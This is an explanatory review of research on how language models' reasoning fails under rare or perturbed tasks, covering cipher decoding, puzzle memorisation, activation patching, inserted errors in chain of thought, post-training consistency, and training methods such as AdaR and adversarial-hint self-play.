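Suppose two words fit a coded message equally well except at one letter. The model's decoding of that letter favours the correct word by 9 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common. Multiplying these odds gives 100 to 9 in favour of the wrong word. If the decoding favoured the correct word by 999 to 1, the combined odds would be about 10 to 1 in favour of the correct word. A preference for common answers therefore does the most harm when a model's intermediate steps are uncertain, and we would expect it to matter less as models become more accurate.

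The same preference could explain why models gave the well-known answer to puzzles that a small edit had made easy, such as the chameleon puzzle.

### One cipher, three patterns

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers to compare the explanations. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B seven-letter words and nonsense strings, encoded with every shift from 1 to 25, and asked the models to show their work letter by letter. Each string split into exactly two tokens, so token count could not make the rarer strings harder. The models ran at temperature 0, which leaves little room for random sampling error.

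The results showed signs of the other three explanations.

- **Probable text:** GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. The most probable answers were words such as "mariner", and the least probable were strings such as "xcbrouw".
- **Long working:** accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again from 20 to 25. A model can decode a shift of 25 by moving each letter forward one place instead of back 25, so the largest shifts take few steps.
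- **Recall:** accuracy jumped at a shift of 13. That shift takes the most steps if a model can count in either direction, but it is the most common one online.

GPT-4 averaged 32% on the ciphers but was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. So it could carry out the procedure, but not reliably with letters. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts with an explicit strategy helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet.

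*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the 2023 tests on o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length. The model did much better than earlier ones on rare versions of tasks, and scored almost the same on them as on common versions. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable.

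Making the tasks harder brought back the gap between common and rare versions. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list alphabetically more accurately than in reverse. It also sometimes used more reasoning tokens for the rare version even when accuracy was nearly equal. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letter of each word 100% of the time and from the second letter 99.9% of the time, but used far more tokens for the second letter.

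Training for reasoning therefore reduced the effect without removing it. Since o1-preview dates from 2024, its scores are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the strongest models of late 2026.

### Memorising and learning at the same time

Critics often treat memorisation and reasoning as alternatives. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests this view with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

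Suppose Amy says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Amy would be one too, and her statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Bob is a knave and Amy is a knight. Now change Bob's statement to "At least one of us is a knave". Bob must then be a knight and Amy a knave. The same method solves both puzzles, but an answer memorised from the first is wrong for the second.

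The team's memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that it also solves after the change).

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and only 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is (90 − 40)/100 = 50%. Random error also raises the score, but a model with the same independent chance p of solving either version scores p(1 − p) on average, which is at most 25%.

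Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. On the training puzzles with eight people, memorisation scores reached about 50%, too high to be explained by random error alone. Changing a puzzle's logic lowered accuracy more than most changes to its wording.

However, the models also improved on puzzles that were not in their training data, including puzzles with more or fewer people, even when they were trained only on answers, with no working. As training continued, Llama 3 memorised more puzzles, yet it failed the changed version of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. This was possible because it was solving more puzzles overall. For example, a model that solves 40% of puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change has a memorisation score of 32% and solves 8% of the changed puzzles. If it later solves all the puzzles and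 fails half of them after a change, its memorisation score rises to 50%, but it also solves 50% of the changed puzzles.

A high memorisation score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing general.

Swapping the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, reduced accuracy the most, almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. Training the models on puzzles that all used the usual roles would have strengthened that association.

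### Inside three small models

Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure inside a model. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, gave three open models 677 GSM8K problems, each in its original form and in a rewrite with different names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" instead of "$5". The table shows how often each model solved the original but not the rewrite.

| Model | All rewrites | New names | New number format | Failures fixed by patching |
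|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

We can't calculate the drop in accuracy from these rates, because the team did not report how often a model failed the original but solved the rewrite. The 63.1% is surprisingly high. If it is a share of all the pairs, as it appears to be, Mistral solved at least 63.1% of the originals in that group, whereas an earlier version solved only 42% of the originals in Apple's test. The problems may have been unusually easy for Mistral, or the scoring may have exaggerated the changes.

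The last column comes from activation patching. Han and colleagues ran the model on the rewritten problem but replaced part of its internal state at one layer with the state from the original problem. If this restores the right answer, the failure depends on information that passes through that layer.

Patching fixed most of Llama 3's failures but almost none of Mistral's or Qwen's. In those two models, the effect of the rewrite seems to spread across many layers, so correcting one layer is not enough. Models of similar size can therefore fail on similar rewrites for different internal reasons.

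Failures were hard to repair even when the team knew where they arose. The best repair for each model fixed 12.2% of Llama 3's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Switching off one component of a layer restored the right answer more often, in up to 46 of Llama 3's 60 failures and 29 of Qwen's. The team tried this at every layer, so each failure had many chances to be fixed. Even so, an answer that changes back when part of the network is switched off was probably already borderline.

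### Early mistakes and lasting doubt

A model's token probabilities also contain clues about how it fails. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured uncertainty at each token in several ways, including entropy:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, H is 0.69. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, H is 0.06.

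The team trained a simple classifier to predict from these measures whether an answer would be wrong. They separated two kinds of failure by giving it the first 128 tokens of the working, then the first 256, and so on up to the full text.

In a **committed failure**, the classifier predicts best from only the early part of the working. The team interprets this to mean that the model settles on a wrong approach early and that what it writes afterwards adds little information. Under **persistent uncertainty**, predictions keep improving until the end of the working, as if the model never settles on an approach.

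The predicted patterns appeared in 20 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The models ranged from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But each label describes a whole combination, not an individual answer. Early uncertainty might just reflect a difficult question, so the pattern doesn't prove that an early decision caused the failure.

A common remedy called self-consistency takes the majority answer from several attempts. This works when errors vary from one attempt to the next. If a model makes the same early mistake every time, its answers will be wrong, but their agreement will make them look reliable. In Humanity's First Exam, nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions that it missed repeatedly, and more attempts would not fix those.

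### Errors inserted into the working

If models fail because they lose track, an error partway through their working should lead them to wrong answers. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took correct working on 600 competition problems that every model had solved, stopped it at one of five points, and altered it. Each model then continued from its own altered working eight times.

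The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. Most models recovered from nearly all of them, reaching the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after up to five consecutive wrong steps.

Recovery often began with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not quite right". Normally about 15% of sentences in the reasoning expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences.

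A faithful paraphrase did the most harm of any alteration, even though it contained no errors. It lowered the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 8%, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the paraphrase came early, four models wrote about 60% less than before. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models correct themselves. Paraphrasing also changed more text than the other alterations did, because it rewrote everything up to that point instead of a single step.

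A more direct test of the effect of doubt was to add the word "Wait" after each alteration on a set of logic problems. This raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points when the alteration was an unrelated chain of thought inserted early in the reasoning, but by under 3 points for most other alterations.

Success depends more on which model continues the reasoning than on which model wrote the earlier steps. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97% of problems when it continued from an altered version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The smaller model succeeded on 67% when it continued from QwQ-32B's reasoning, only slightly more than the 65% it achieved when continuing from its own.

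Recovery can be expensive. A Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's working 167% longer, while random characters added only 6%.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found that small models recovered much less. They gave 13 models the opening steps of a GSM8K solution, sometimes with a false equation such as 9 × 4 = 15. The false equations lowered the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, and that of larger models by much less. The models were completing someone else's solution, so some may have treated the given steps as settled. Converting minutes to seconds partway through still lowered the accuracy of medium-sized models by more than 5%. The conversion is correct, but a model must later undo it.

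Models may also correct themselves less often in ordinary use than after an inserted error. A blatant mistake is probably easier to notice than a plausible one the model made itself. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted how often a model both signalled a change of mind and substantially revised its plan. DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 5% of its solutions to MATH problems, and these changes did not reliably improve accuracy.

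### Does the written working show how the model got its answer?

Experiments on a model's written reasoning are informative only if that reasoning affects the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science here as "far from settled".

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that "reasoning" describes the format of a model's output, not the logic of the system that produces it. The model does apply the same function to choose each token, whether or not the text looks like an argument. But this repetition alone can't show that the model isn't reasoning, because a computer processor also repeats a fixed set of operations when it runs a program that follows logical rules.

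One of the two claims in dispute is that the written steps influence the answer. The experiments with inserted errors support this claim, since changing the steps changed the answers of small models, and changing only the style of the steps affected larger models.

The evidence is much weaker for the other claim, that the steps give a complete and accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Thoria and colleagues cite work in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal state well before the model wrote it. Prabhakar and colleagues found that a chain of thought could help even when the worked examples in the prompt were invalid, as long as the words the model wrote made the right answer more probable.

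Reading a model's working can therefore suggest why it failed, but a tester needs to change the suspected step to confirm it.

### What training does to consistency

Post-training is the stage in which developers train a model to solve problems after it has learned from general text. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training makes models more consistent or only more accurate. They wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems and gave each model 16 attempts at every paraphrase. A paraphrase counted as solved if at least one attempt was right.

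| Model | Stage | Solved all three paraphrases | Solved at least one | Of those, not all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before post-training | 26% | 53% | 51% |
| | Supervised training | 58% | 75% | 23% |
| | Developer's release | 84% | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Before post-training | 33% | 55% | 40% |
| | Supervised training | 65% | 81% | 20% |
| | Developer's release | 87% | 90% | 3% |
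| DeepSeek-Math 7B | Before post-training | 5% | 22% | 77% |
| | Supervised training | 21% | 46% | 54% |
| | Developer's release | 20% | 45% | 56% |

In the supervised training, the models learned from written solutions, many of them by a stronger model. The developer of the Qwen3 models also had them write their own answers and learn from a larger model's token probabilities at each step. DeepSeek-Math's developer instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, but the released model was no more consistent than the version with only supervised training.

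This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning fails to improve consistency. Li and colleagues did their own supervised training, while the developers of the released models had used a different supervised stage. The released models also differ in their underlying model, training data and how much text they could generate. The team presents the results as a comparison of finished models, not a controlled test of each method.

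Random error also contributes to the last column. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whatever the wording. It would solve a given paraphrase at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time, and all three paraphrases 54% of the time. About 46% of the problems it solved would look sensitive to wording. With a 30% chance per attempt, only about 1% would. The fall from 51% to 6% for Qwen3-4B could therefore come largely from higher accuracy, without any change in how the model handles wording.

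Even 84% is a lenient measure, because it requires only one success in 16 for each paraphrase.

Post-training can also enable a model to solve new problems. On the 60 hardest problems, the team counted a problem as solved if any of 224 attempts was right. These attempts covered the original problem, paraphrases, translations and versions with new numbers. Supervised training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 47% to 77%, and the released model reached 90%. If post-training had only made existing abilities more reliable, we would expect much smaller gains with so many attempts.

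### Training on new numbers and misleading hints

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a bad method that happens to give the right answer. *AdaR* (Lai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reduces that risk by training models on problems with changed numbers. A language model turns each problem into a template and a short program that calculates the answer. Software then changes the numbers, runs the program to get the new answer, and discards versions that fail its checks. A method that depends on the original numbers will usually fail on the new ones and earn no reward.

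The team compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of problems, 9,000.

| Model | Ordinary training: GSM8K | Ordinary training: GSM-Symbolic | AdaR: GSM8K | AdaR: GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 87.0% | 81.3% | 91.8% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 81.4% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.1% | 67.1% | 77.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between the two benchmarks narrowed for every model, from 5.6 to 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math and by about 2 points for the others. This suggests that AdaR improved robustness as well as general accuracy.

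Better arithmetic explains part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-Math carried out the calculations in a given program with 68.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 90.8% after AdaR. Its accuracy at writing a program for each problem, which tests understanding of the method, was also higher after AdaR, at 81.0% compared with 69.5%.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, left the problems alone and trained models to resist misleading hints. One model plays two roles. As the adversary, it writes a plausible hint that leads towards a wrong answer. As the solver, it attempts the problem with and without the hint. The adversary's reward is

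success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint.

If the solver succeeds on seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the adversary earns a reward of 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. The adversary earns nothing on a problem the solver can't solve even without the hint. The solver is rewarded for right answers with or without the hint, so the adversary has to change its hints as the solver improves.

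After this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints, up from 47.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same computing budget raised the average to between 52.1% and 53.7%.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar changes?

A model trained on one kind of change may learn to handle only that kind. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested Qwen3-4B on changes it had not been trained on.

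| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, simple edits (accuracy) | 93.9% | 97.4% |
| MATH-Perturb, hard edits (accuracy) | 73.9% | 79.1% |
| Distractions in general-knowledge questions (loss) | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| Distractions in elementary science questions (loss) | 19.0 | 16.2 |
| Irrelevant facts in school mathematics (loss) | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The model became harder to distract on two of the three distraction tests. It did not improve on school mathematics, the test closest to its training, although it had little room to improve there. Accuracy on MATH-Perturb's hard edits rose by 5.2 points, but accuracy on the simple edits also rose, so the gap between them narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better mathematics in general, not from a better ability to notice when an edit changes the solution. A model trained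 with ordinary reinforcement learning might have made similar gains, but the table doesn't include one.

AdaR's gains depended heavily on the model. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math scored 14.2 points higher with AdaR than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but DeepSeekMath scored only 1.9 points higher and Llama 3 only 1.5. Lai and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough mathematical knowledge to find a correct method before training can reward it. They did not test large reasoning models.

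Llama 3.1 8B's gains from training on its own failures carried over to new templates, but in the ordering test, the gains from reinforcement learning shrank on longer lines.
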